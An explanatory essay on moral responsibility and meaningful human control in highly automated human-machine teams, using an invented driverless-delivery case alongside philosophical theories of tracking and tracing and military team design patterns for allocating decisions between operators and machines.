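# Moral responsibility and operator control in highly automated human-machine teams

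## What makes an operator responsible and in control

A highly automated human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more automated systems that share a task and depend on each other to do it, with the automated systems doing most of the work. Examples include a driver with a self-steering car and a programmer with software agents that write the code. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) lists two features that distinguish a team from a person using a tool. Each member's results depend on what the others do, and the arrangement usually outlasts a single interaction. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the system while it is in use. After an accident, people tend to look to the operator first for an answer. Whether that is fair depends on what the operator could know and do at the time, much of which designers, managers and regulators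 will have determined long before.

This section uses an invented case throughout. A company runs driverless delivery vehicles in a city, and one operator supervises eight of them from a desk. The vehicles steer, brake and choose their routes without her. When the software cannot find an ordinary way past an obstacle, it sends her an alert with a camera image and a proposed manoeuvre. She can approve the manoeuvre, reject it or order the vehicle to stop. Her contract makes her "responsible for the safe operation" of the eight vehicles. One afternoon a parked lorry blocks a street, and a vehicle proposes passing it through the cycle lane. Two other alerts are waiting. She approves, the vehicle pulls out, and it injures a cyclist coming up from behind, outside the camera image.

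### Four senses of "responsible"

An operator may be responsible in some senses of the word but not in others. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility concerns how far a person's actions shaped an outcome. To decide whether someone was a cause at all, Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The operator's approval meets this test because without it the vehicle would have stayed behind the lorry. So do the lorry driver's choice of parking place and an engineer's earlier decision to let the software propose cycle lanes. Investigators can use the test to identify causes to examine, but not to rank them or assign blame.

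Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a post, whether or not the holder can carry them out. The operator's contract gives her this responsibility. Porter and colleagues propose four criteria for assigning such duties well. The employer should state the duty clearly, and the duty should suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a duty nobody can perform is instant takeover of an autonomous vehicle. The operator's contract does poorly against these criteria. "Safe operation" does not tell her what to do, and studying one image carefully conflicts with her duty to the two vehicles still waiting.

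Legal responsibility means being liable to pay compensation, obey an order or suffer punishment. Porter and colleagues treat a causal contribution as necessary for it. *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for safety-critical systems with AI components, allows an exception. Someone who made no causal contribution can still be vicariously responsible in law, as employers often are. The company may therefore owe the cyclist money whatever anyone concludes about the operator.

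Moral responsibility is the most important kind of responsibility here. A person is morally responsible for an outcome when others can fairly ask her to answer for it, and blame or praise her for it. Porter and colleagues hold that the vehicle cannot be morally responsible because an AI system cannot choose to act differently than it does, but that the company can be because it is made up of people who can choose.

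An operator's contract can establish that she was in charge of a vehicle, but the claim that she is morally to blame for an injury needs a separate argument.

### The conditions for blame

Philosophers usually set two requirements for moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes them as a control condition (the person had enough control or freedom in acting) and an epistemic condition (the person knew enough about the act and its consequences). Other accounts divide these requirements further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of possible consequences, and freedom to choose. Devitt (2022), writing about civilian harm caused by military human-AI teams, asks whether the person knew the situation, could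 intervene, and acted without coercion. Together these lists yield four conditions: a causal contribution, knowledge, the ability to act otherwise, and freedom from coercion. Automation can remove any of them even if the operator's job description stays the same.

The first question is whether the operator contributes causally to the outcome. Suppose a software update lets the vehicles enter a cycle lane on their own whenever the software rates the lane as clear, and alerts the operator only afterwards. Her name is still on the shift log, but she no longer contributes to the manoeuvre. In larger systems, people may still contribute, but their individual contributions can be hard to isolate. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and inadequate follow-up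 of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame a single person.

Knowledge is easier to lose, because the operator depends on what the system shows her. One Therac-25 operator testified that the machine produced so many cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to patient safety, that she had become used to ignoring them. She missed the ones that came before an overdose. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard after mistaking it for an attacking military aircraft. Two warships nearby had correctly identified it as civilian, but their captains did not object because they assumed that the cruiser's advanced Aegis system had given its crew information they lacked. Devitt concludes from such cases that a person who cannot critically examine the machine's output is not well enough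 informed to be responsible for the decision. The exception is that people who caused their own ignorance cannot use it as an excuse. If the delivery vehicle has a rear camera and the operator hid its feed to tidy her screen, her excuse is much weaker.

An operator's ability to act otherwise depends on having enough time as much as on having the right controls. If a vehicle completes a manoeuvre in two seconds, but the operator needs four seconds to read the alert and send a stop command, the operator cannot prevent a resulting accident even with a working stop button.

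Coercion in an office is usually less obvious than a threat. For example, the company might set a target for alerts cleared per hour and dismiss operators who reject too many proposals. Devitt worries about systems that "nudge or coerce" people into compliance with an algorithm's assessment, but nudging and coercing are quite different pressures. A nudge leaves the choice with the operator, while a credible threat of dismissal takes some of it away, though probably not all. Such pressure therefore seems to reduce blame by degrees.

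When operators remain formally responsible but these conditions are not met, people blame whoever was nearest to the accident. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on software agents that write and change code, describes this as responsibility following proximity rather than control. Other writers call the person in that position a moral crumple zone. An organisation can move the responsibility to the role that already holds the controls, or give the operator the missing authority, information, tools and time. If it does neither, the person blamed for the next accident will again have been unable to prevent it.

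### In the loop and on the loop

Organisations often respond to such worries by promising to keep a human "in the loop", which means that the machine acts only when the operator approves. An operator is "on the loop" if the machine acts unless she stops it. When an operator in the loop is too busy to respond, the vehicle stays behind the lorry and the parcel arrives late, whereas with an operator on the loop it waits a few seconds and pulls out, putting the cyclist at risk.

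Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person can be present and able to influence part of a process without being in control. The more morally important parts may be out of reach, or the person may lack information and options, as when the whole job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They add that even a large causal contribution might not be enough for control if the person cannot respond well under the circumstances or does not understand what the system can actually do.

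The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided supervision of automation into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Being in or on the loop covers only monitoring and intervening. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) observe that monitoring is the hardest function to sustain, since attention drifts and anomalies come to look familiar. They argue that for AI agents, which take many small steps on their own, much of effective supervision has to move to the planning before and the learning after. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. If she approves each message, she gains nothing by delegating, but if she checks only the overall pattern, she will miss a breach of confidence. The delivery operator is somewhere in between.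 She does face separate decisions, but someone else made the most important one months earlier, when deciding whether a cycle lane counts as a way round a lorry.

### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a definition of control that would fit such cases. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners endorsed it although, according to the two philosophers, nobody had a detailed theory of it. In their theory, a system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons (tracking) and its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing). Both conditions come from the philosophy of free will, which is relevant because philosophers often understand free will as whatever capacities a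 person needs to meet the control condition for responsibility (Timpe 2018).

This account of operator responsibility starts from a 1998 theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. As compatibilists, they hold that people can be responsible for an action even if prior causes fully explain it. In their theory, responsibility depends on "guidance control", which means that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the agent's own.

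The first part concerns how the process would behave if the reasons were different. An agoraphobic man who sees that someone in the street needs help may know that he ought to go out, yet be unable to. He is excused because his decision process does not respond to a strong reason that he himself recognises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea beyond the brain. If a person acts through a machine, the machine is part of the process that produces the action, so the machine's behaviour must vary with the reasons too.

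To make "vary with" precise they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick thought that a true and justified belief may still fall short of knowledge, because the believer could have been right by luck. Someone watches a tennis final, leaves the room, comes back to see the favourite win, and switches off. Unknown to the viewer, rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. The favourite does go on to win, so the belief is true, but the viewer would have held it even if he had lost. Knowledge has to follow the facts across such possibilities. For a machine that reports whether some fact P holds, say that a cyclist is approaching, this gives two conditionals:

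1. If P were false, the machine would not register P.
2. If P were true, the machine would register P.

Good results do not prove that a system meets these conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies without error. It was responding to snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a delivery vehicle that has never hit a cyclist may have driven only in streets where cyclists keep to the left.

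Besides registering facts, the system must respond to what people have reason to do about them, and change its behaviour when those reasons change. It does not need to understand morality in general or be perfect. For systems that work with probabilities, the two philosophers accept a reasonable threshold of reliability, set according to the purpose. Designers can also meet the threshold by changing the system's surroundings. For example, a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if the city gives it a lane that no cyclist can enter.

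Reasons also differ in how far they lie from the action. Baum and colleagues adopt a distinction between near reasons, such as the reason to brake now, and distant ones, such as a plan, a value or a commitment that goes with a role. A self-driving car can yield to every pedestrian and merge flawlessly while failing to serve its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The delivery vehicle may have swerved smoothly into the cycle lane, but it failed to respond to the more distant reason that nobody should put a cyclist at risk to deliver a parcel two minutes sooner.

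### The tracing condition

The second part of guidance control is that the decision process must be the agent's own. This excludes people who have been brainwashed or manipulated, because the reasons they respond to are someone else's. For Fischer and Ravizza, a person makes a decision process her own by seeing that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to her because of them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has therefore accepted responsibility for the result.

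Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine this with an idea that nearly all parties to the free-will debate accept, which is that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If someone had drugged his tea, that person would be responsible instead.

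Philosophers generally trace responsibility for a later act to an earlier act by the same person. When a machine has many makers, responsibility must be traced across the people involved. The tracing condition therefore requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects. Operators have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

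The condition is harder to meet than it looks. In the weapons debate, one side holds that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Another, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven associate with Roorda, holds that a commander can keep enough control without such a decision by following established NATO targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that procedures are enough. A general would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the laws of war in the place where it is used, its resistance to tampering and its operators' training, and requiring these judgments does not ensure that the general is able to make them.

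### When the conditions come apart

Each condition can hold without the other. Suppose the delivery vehicles respond to traffic law, to cyclists and to the city's wish to keep school streets clear well enough to pass any reasonable threshold for tracking. The engineers know the vehicles' remaining weaknesses but assume that the operators will deal with them, and do not see themselves as answerable for what happens on the road. The operators accept that they are answerable but believe that the vehicles have no such weaknesses. Tracing fails even though tracking holds, because nobody both understands the weaknesses and accepts being answerable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and commanders of autonomous weapons. They call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should answer although nobody meets the conditions for blame.

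In the reverse case, the vehicles treat any lane without a freshly painted line as open road. A safety engineer has the test results that show this on her desk but has not read them, though she knows that the public will hold her to account for the fleet. Tracking fails because the vehicles don't respond to a reason that she and everyone else at the company accept. Tracing holds because she was in a position to understand the problem. The harm is no less serious, but she can be asked to answer for it, and the charge would be negligence.

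Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case that strains their own theory, in which a commander gains an advantage in an unlawful attack by using a weapon he knows cannot comply with the laws of war. They say that both conditions for meaningful human control hold, since the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. This gives the right verdict on blame, but it also means that a system can be under meaningful human control and do terrible things. They accept this because they regard control as necessary for a good system but not sufficient. When they turn to cars, however, they say that the vehicle should follow society's traffic rules and not one driver's peculiar reading of them. Much therefore depends on whose reasons count, which the theory leaves to be argued case by case. For example, a delivery company that tunes its fleet for speed could claim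 that the vehicles track its reasons exactly, while cyclists would want their own reasons to count too.

### Does responsibility require control?

All of this assumes that people are responsible only for what they control. The drunk driver fits this assumption because, although he lacks control when he crashes, he had it when he ordered the drinks. Vicarious liability does drop the requirement, as a rule about who pays. Baum and colleagues defend a related moral view, that whoever sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does, even without fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. That opportunity is also a kind of control, and an operator who came on shift an hour ago and has no say over the settings never had it.

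The ability to act otherwise is a more disputable condition of responsibility. Sie (2005), in *Ordinary Wrongdoing and Responsibility Worth Wanting*, illustrates an argument of Harry Frankfurt's with a friend who does not phone on your birthday because she does not think it important enough. Her phone happens to be broken, so she could not have called, but you still blame her because the broken phone had nothing to do with her silence. Similarly, suppose the delivery operator's stop button is broken, but she never tries to press it because she is watching football. She is to blame for not watching the road, but it is much less clear that she is to blame for the injury, which pressing the button would not have prevented. The ability to act otherwise therefore seems dispensable when blaming someone for her conduct, but hard to do without when blaming her for an outcome.

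*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, November 2026) challenges control-based theories more thoroughly. Longo studies teams of human operators and drone swarms in disaster response, and objects that these theories presuppose a person who can always intervene knowingly, deliberately and with full awareness of the situation, which nobody supervising a swarm can do. Longo adopts Sie's "traffic-participation view", on which responsible people are competent participants in a practice that has rules. They are generally able to recognise the reasons that matter, respond to them within their role, and answer to others through praise, blame, correction and review, but they need not control or deliberate over everything they do. Longo wants designers to focus more on whether the organisation and its technology sustain that competence than on whether the operator "stays in control".

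Sie's earlier paper explains why the feedback matters. People blame a colleague who arrives very late for an important meeting, but if a colleague suddenly falls asleep during it, they are puzzled and then concerned. Sie argues that the late colleague may disagree about how much punctuality matters, and that blaming her brings the disagreement into the open by pressing her to apologise, explain or defend herself. This is how people learn what others expect, and sometimes change it. Longo applies the idea to reviews after an incident, which should distinguish incompetence or overload from culpable violation, and both from reasonable disagreement with the rule. Holroyd (2026), in *Responsibly Navigating Social Practices*, adds that the norms of a practice can conflict, so complying is sometimes neither possible nor desirable, and that responsible people are those who respond to norms well.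 For example, the delivery operator cannot both clear every alert immediately and study every image, so letting the queue grow and reporting the conflict would be a responsible way to break the rule about alerts.

Defenders of control have a good reply. In the theory that Longo cites, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not treat constant awareness and constant readiness to intervene as the ideal. They deny that control requires direct or continuous intervention, and they allow the controlling person to be a designer. The participation view also seems to bring control back under another name. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds at the core of Hart's work the idea that responsibility rests on the capacities to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and to direct one's own behaviour. These are very nearly the capacities to "recognise the relevant reasons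 and respond to them".

An account based on general competence overlooks the circumstances of the particular occasion. An operator may have ten good years of experience, know every rule and learn from every review, and still face one alert that shows no cyclist and leaves no time to look for one. Her standing in the practice does not make it fair to blame her for that injury. Sie's own examples support this, since an operator who misses a warning because three arrived together is more like the colleague who fell asleep than the one who came late. Longo does not give up on control either, and holds later in the same report that a supervisor in name only closes no responsibility gap and that effective oversight requires causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions.

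Control therefore remains a condition for blaming a particular person for a particular harm, and the participation view is better read as an account of how people become and remain able to exercise control. That view also requires that operators learn how their decisions turned out, which is easy to miss when attention is on the stop button. If a company never tells its operators the results of the manoeuvres they approved, they may have every power to intervene but no way to find out which approvals were mistakes.

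## Dividing decisions between the operator and the machine

Months before the lorry blocked the street, an engineer at the delivery company let the software propose cycle lanes as a way round obstacles. This probably looked like a routing setting, but it was also a decision about who would bear a risk, and it determined much of what the operator could do later. Designing for control starts with finding and recording such decisions.

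*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines a moral decision as one that affects human values such as physical safety, privacy or equality. The effect may be direct or come through someone else's later choice, and deciding to do nothing or to pass the matter on also counts. By this definition, the delivery company faces many moral decisions, including whether a vehicle may enter a cycle lane, how close it may pass to a pedestrian, how long the company keeps the street video, whether a vehicle may stop across a dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs, and which of three waiting alerts appears first on the operator's screen. Staying behind the lorry is also a moral decision, since a stationary vehicle can hold up an ambulance.

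Van Diggelen and colleagues propose that designers find the less obvious entries by writing scenarios with people who know the work, covering both days when everything goes to plan and days when it does not. The group then checks each scenario against a list of values to find points where serving one value means giving up some of another. For example, a robot that searches a house for signs of terrorism reduces the residents' privacy to make the neighbourhood safer. At each such point, the designers ask who decides, when, with what information and under how much time pressure. The military version includes soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians. The delivery company should invite cyclists, because one of them would surely have asked what the camera shows behind the vehicle.

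### Marking where the machine may act

Designers then use the list to mark the situations in which the machine may act. Makers of automated cars already do half of this by specifying an operational design domain, a set of conditions such as road types, weather and other road users in which the automation should work. Outside that domain, a human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, object that such a domain covers only what a system can do. They add what it ought to do, and call the result a moral operational design domain. Common sense is enough to tell us that a hammer can serve as a weapon but ought to drive nails. The judgement is harder for a delivery vehicle that fits into a cycle lane, because whether it ought to be there depends on the hour, the cyclists and perhaps the parcel's contents.

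Some limits are easy to build in. A geofence keeps a vehicle out of a marked area, and flight envelope protection blocks pilot commands that would take an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe Goalkeeper, a naval anti-missile system that fires on its own only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, conditions in which targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. They add that if a system is dangerous and unpredictable enough, its permitted domain may be empty, which amounts to a ban.

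Moral limits are harder to build into a system when people can't measure what matters or disagree about it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore expect the boundaries of the domain to remain unclear, and they want people rather than the AI to decide when to go outside it.

### Representations, authority and links

The explicit domain is one of four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed to help engineers apply the tracking and tracing conditions. The group, which included engineers, computer scientists and philosophers, developed the properties through structured brainstorming. They illustrated them with automated cars and a hiring system that scores video interviews, but did not test them on a working system.

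Another property is that the people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, of who is doing what, and of each other's limits. If a driver believes that the car is steering while the car's software treats the driver as being in control, nobody is steering. The delivery operator's case could involve a less obvious mismatch. Suppose her screen labelled the cycle lane "clear". She would take this to mean that no cyclist was coming, but the label would mean only that the forward camera had detected no object.

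An operator and a machine can have compatible representations that are both wrong. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the recent war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. It is unclear whether AI had any part in choosing the target, but a person and a machine working from that list would have agreed that the school was a military facility.

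The next property concerns power. Following earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, the group holds that for each person

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Ability includes tools and time as well as skill. A manager who has the final say on every hire but only signs what the scoring system recommends has authority without the ability to use it. So does a delivery operator who may approve a move into a cycle lane but cannot see who is in it. The company can improve her ability by adding a rear camera, or it can take the decision away from her and make whoever writes the rule that replaces it responsible. Adding a line to her contract telling her to be careful would give her more responsibility without making her more able to meet it.

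Finally, explicit links should connect what the AI does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A forward link exists if a person making a morally important choice knows at the time that she will answer for its effects. A backward link lets investigators easily trace an outcome to the human decisions behind it. The group admits that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. For the cycle-lane rule, the company would record who approved it, what they knew about cyclists and which software version contained it. A record reconstructed after the accident provides only the backward link, because nobody knew when making the choice that they would answer for it.

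Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the four properties necessary but not jointly sufficient. Each property is also a matter of degree, and they do not specify how much is enough. The properties are therefore more useful for spotting what a design lacks than for certifying that it is under control.

### Controllers near and far

Meaningful human control theory began with a weapon and its operator. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) includes many more people. It reviews work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, compares five related theories, and proposes a framework for autonomous systems in general. The framework places the technology and its user at the centre, designers, manufacturers and trainers further out, and regulators and society furthest out. Calvert calls the people close to the system's operation "proximal"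 and the others "distal".

In this scheme, the delivery operator is a remote supervisor on the boundary between the two groups. Calvert suggests that a remote supervisor can provide redundancy by taking over when control by the user and the machine is failing. Earlier theory did not require redundancy, and the requirement exposes a weakness in the delivery company's design. Its vehicles have no one aboard, so the operator is both the main human controller and the backup. If three alerts arrive together, she is too busy to act as the backup. A real backup would have to be independent of her, such as a rear sensor that stops the vehicle from pulling out even if she has approved the move.

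Calvert also treats control as something that changes after release. Designers and regulators can deliberately alter the software, training or rules, which Calvert calls explicit distal updating. After the injury, the company could bar the whole fleet from cycle lanes overnight, which no operator could do. Implicit proximal updating happens on the job, as the operator gains experience or the machine learns from new data.

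Calvert counts the machine's own learning as a way to improve control, which seems too generous. A vehicle that has taught itself to pass closer to parked cars may drive better, but its operator still expects it to behave as it did before. The American directive on autonomous weapons is stricter and requires new testing if a weapon's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning.

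To apply the framework, a design team identifies the parts of the system, then the people and machines that can control it from close by and from further away. The team traces the chain of control through them, checks each one's knowledge, ability and backups, and then examines whether the machine responds to human reasons. Calvert concedes that the last step is difficult to capture in the framework, because the team has to define and validate the reasons separately for every system. The method is therefore better at showing who could have acted than whether the machine behaves well.

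### Five patterns of control

After listing the decisions and mapping the people involved, designers still have to settle who acts when. They can do this with a team design pattern, a reusable description of who does what, who decides and who monitors whom. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) draw such patterns as small cartoons in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*. Human and machine figures hold up blocks of work, with red blocks for moral work and arrows showing work passing from one figure to another.

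In the simplest pattern, the machine does everything that is not morally sensitive, while a person watches, halts the machine when a moral decision comes up, and makes that decision. The drawing of this pattern shows that the person must also notice when a decision is a moral one, a job that designers easily forget. If the person misses a moral decision, the machine carries on and in effect makes it. Researchers have since compared several such designs in a medical triage experiment.

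Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five patterns of control in order of increasing complexity. Each depends on a particular state of mind in the people who exercise it.

| Pattern | Who controls what, and when | Mental state required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One operator controls the machine's actions as they happen | Situation awareness | Small reconnaissance drone |
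| Distributed real-time | Several operators together control its actions as they happen | Distributed situation awareness | Reaper aircraft |
| Prior | An operator prescribes its actions beforehand | Anticipatory awareness | Harpy loitering munition |
| Goal-based | An operator sets a goal beforehand and the machine chooses the actions | Anticipatory awareness and system understanding | Fictional "slaughterbots" |
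| Teaming | People and machines steer their joint work as the need arises | Justified team trust | Soldiers and robot dogs searching a house |

Real-time control covers steering a robot by hand and supervising one that mostly runs itself, as long as it obeys immediately and exactly. The operator needs situation awareness, which is an accurate understanding of what is happening and what is about to happen. Van Diggelen and colleagues include moral facts in this, such as who each option would affect. For example, the pilot of a small reconnaissance drone has to know where the drone is and whether it is filming someone's bedroom. She loses control when the radio link fails, when events move too fast for her to react, or when she misunderstands the situation, as the delivery operator did.

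When one person cannot keep up, several can share the work. A Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can carry missiles, has a pilot and a sensor operator, often supported by a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. The team must have the complete picture between them, even if no single member does. Control fails when someone has a crucial piece of information but neither acts on it nor passes it on. This happened in an older kind of team when the captains of ships near the Vincennes knew that the aircraft it shot down was civilian but kept quiet.

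Prior control is for cases when nobody can intervene in time. The machine may be underwater or under radio silence, it may have to react too fast for a person, or there may be too many machines to supervise. The operator then gives precise instructions in advance and needs anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine the morally important situations the machine may meet. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, circles for up to two hours looking for a radar with a given signature and attacks it without further human involvement. Because of the time limit, the operator has to predict only two hours ahead. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a drone that photographs a village at low altitude along a route that avoids sacred buildings. If it meets a funeral procession that its operator did not foresee, she may have lost control, even though the drone follows her instructions perfectly.

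In less predictable environments, writing instructions for every action is impossible or takes too long. With goal-based control, the operator states only the goal, so she must also understand how the machine turns goals into actions. She can do this without engineering training. The user of a car's navigation system knows that it keeps to the roads, and for most trips that is enough. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film made to raise alarm about autonomous weapons, shows microdrones that receive a photograph of a face and hunt for the person. To control them, an operator would have to know what they do when the target stands in a crowd, when two people look alike, or when a scarf hides half the face. Van Diggelen and colleagues think it unlikely that any operator could know this, and judge the weapon insufficiently controllable. Trusting the manufacturer does not solve the problem, because the manufacturer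 knows even less about the particular street where the drones are used.

Teaming would replace single instructions with ongoing coordination. For example, two soldiers might clear a building with two dog-shaped robots that scout ahead. One robot finds a hidden compartment and alerts the soldiers, and the other detects a man in a closet with its thermal camera. The soldiers don't need to steer the robots constantly or foresee everything, but they must stay ready to step in. They also need justified trust that the robots will pursue the right goals and coordinate when necessary. If the soldiers trust the robots to do more than they can, they will fail to step in when needed.

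### Choosing the simplest pattern

Van Diggelen and colleagues chose the five patterns from a larger set because these cover the kinds of military system most under debate. The patterns in the full set differ in what people control (the machine's actions, its goal or the joint activity), when they control it, and who does so (one person, several people, or people and machines together). With three options for each, there are 27 combinations. The five leave out, for example, lane-keeping assistance, where the driver and the car both act on the steering in real time. They also leave out a control station from which one person directs a ship by setting waypoints, which is goal-based control in real time. Van Diggelen and colleagues call all 27 combinations viable, which seems optimistic, since it is hard to picture one person controlling a joint activity entirely in advance.

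They advise using a more complex pattern only for a compelling reason. A machine that pursues goals has to be explainable, and a machine teammate has to model what its partners know and need. More complex patterns are also harder to test. It is harder to name a responsible person when more people share control, and indirect control lets each of them say that the machine misunderstood. Speed, radio silence, poor communication and large numbers can justify the extra complexity. High risk and unpredictability favour a simpler pattern.

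These considerations can conflict. If a machine is in an unpredictable place with no radio link, its operator cannot use real-time control and cannot foresee enough for prior control. Teaming is meant to handle such cases, but according to the same paper it is not yet feasible. The sensible course is for designers to exclude such situations from the machine's domain so that it is not used in them.

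### Three situations for the delivery fleet

The company can leave the cycle-lane decision to real-time control if the connection is good, the operator can see behind the vehicle, and the vehicle waits for her answer. The same vehicle already uses other patterns, such as goal-based control when it receives an address and picks its own route. It brakes for a child according to rules that engineers set long before, because no remote operator could react fast enough. The company therefore has to choose a pattern for each decision on its list rather than one for the whole vehicle.

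When the connection drops, the vehicle can't get instructions from its operator. A simple rule to stop where it is fails if the vehicle is on a tram track or outside a fire station. A better rule sends it to the nearest of several stopping places marked beforehand, never by way of a cycle lane. This is prior control, and it works only if the person marking the places has foreseen enough of what could go wrong. One of them may hold a market stall on Saturdays. If the network fails across a whole district, all the vehicles there will head for the same few kerbs. The company can make prediction easier, as the Harpy's designers did, by limiting how long a vehicle may drive without a connection, perhaps to five minutes.

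Growth is the hardest case. If each vehicle sends three alerts an hour and each alert takes ninety seconds, eight vehicles fill 36 minutes of the operator's hour, and forty would fill three hours. The company could hire more operators and give each a district, which is distributed control. The operators would then need a way to tell each other what they learn, such as that a road is closed for a race. The company could also ban the vehicles from cycle lanes, which would settle that decision in advance but slow deliveries. A third option, which will tempt managers, is to give the vehicles a goal such as clearing the backlog by six o'clock. Scale is a recognised reason for a more complex pattern, but a busy street is unpredictable and an error there can injure someone. The company should hire operators or shrink the vehicles' operating domain, and if it can do neither, it should stop adding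 vehicles.

### Do instructions given hours earlier count as control?

A Harpy's operator may be doing something else when it strikes. Van Diggelen and colleagues still consider the operator in control if the instructions were detailed and the operator correctly anticipated the situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise deny that people must act close in time to an event to control it.

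People answer for their earlier acts, but this does not show that earlier instructions count as control. Someone who digs a pit in a footpath is responsible for whoever falls in, but she does not control who that is. The condition that the operator have a correct picture is meant to rule out such cases, but taken literally it makes control a matter of luck. Two operators might send identical drones along identical routes over two villages, neither of them thinking of funerals. If only the first drone meets a funeral procession, then under the literal condition only the second operator was in control, although both knew and did exactly the same things.

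The idea that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed from Nozick gives a better test. Control should depend on how the machine would have behaved across the situations that could reasonably have arisen, including those that did not. By that standard, neither operator had full control, and the second was simply lucky. Instructions given hours earlier can pass the test in open sea or on a fenced test track, where little can change, but they will often fail it in a city. They are more likely to pass if they expire quickly and the machine stops when it meets something they do not cover.

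Van Diggelen and colleagues point out in their 2023 chapter that people have more time to think before an operation than during it, though they know less about the circumstances. The researchers recommend making moral decisions beforehand as far as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

In a small trial, eight soldiers worked with robots in a virtual-reality search and rescue mission. Some said that control mattered to them but should not require them to approve many of the robot's activities. Participants also said that they felt less in control when they did not know what a robot was doing out of sight. Better preparation would reduce the number of approvals, but keeping operators informed about robots they cannot see requires better reporting during the mission. The trial recorded only eight people's impressions of an early design, so it can suggest requirements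 for the next version but little more.

### Can designers keep machines out of moral decisions?

In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues require that humans make all moral decisions. A machine may still carry out a decision that people have already made. A guided torpedo, for example, only executes a choice that its crew made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain ship's sound has somewhat more latitude, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has much more. The researchers concede that no sharp line divides carrying out a decision from making one, so experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

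The demand also conflicts with the chapter's own definition. If every decision that affects human values is a moral decision, a delivery vehicle makes one whenever it chooses how much room to give a pedestrian. The chapter lists locomotion among the tasks without moral content. That may be true of a robot crossing an empty field, but moving through a street is how the delivery vehicle injured the cyclist. The chapter also forbids any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude software that proposes a manoeuvre to the operator, because the proposal influences her decision.

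Van der Waa and colleagues address this problem by reserving the special treatment for situations that are morally important enough to need it, which excludes most steering and braking. However, someone or something has to recognise those situations. An operator who does this must watch all the time. If the machine does it, she has no part in the decision whenever it fails to alert her. The delivery vehicles already work this way, since any manoeuvre that the software classes as ordinary goes ahead without an alert.

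A defender of the strict demand could reply that people choose the threshold and the machine merely applies it. An engineer who requires 99.9% confidence that a lane is empty has already weighed the risk to cyclists against delays. This reply is good only if the engineer knows what the figure means on a wet evening, which requires checking the software's confidence against real streets in such conditions. The demand is therefore defensible in a weaker form, in which people settle the trade-offs in advance and keep the machine's latitude small enough to predict how it will apply them.

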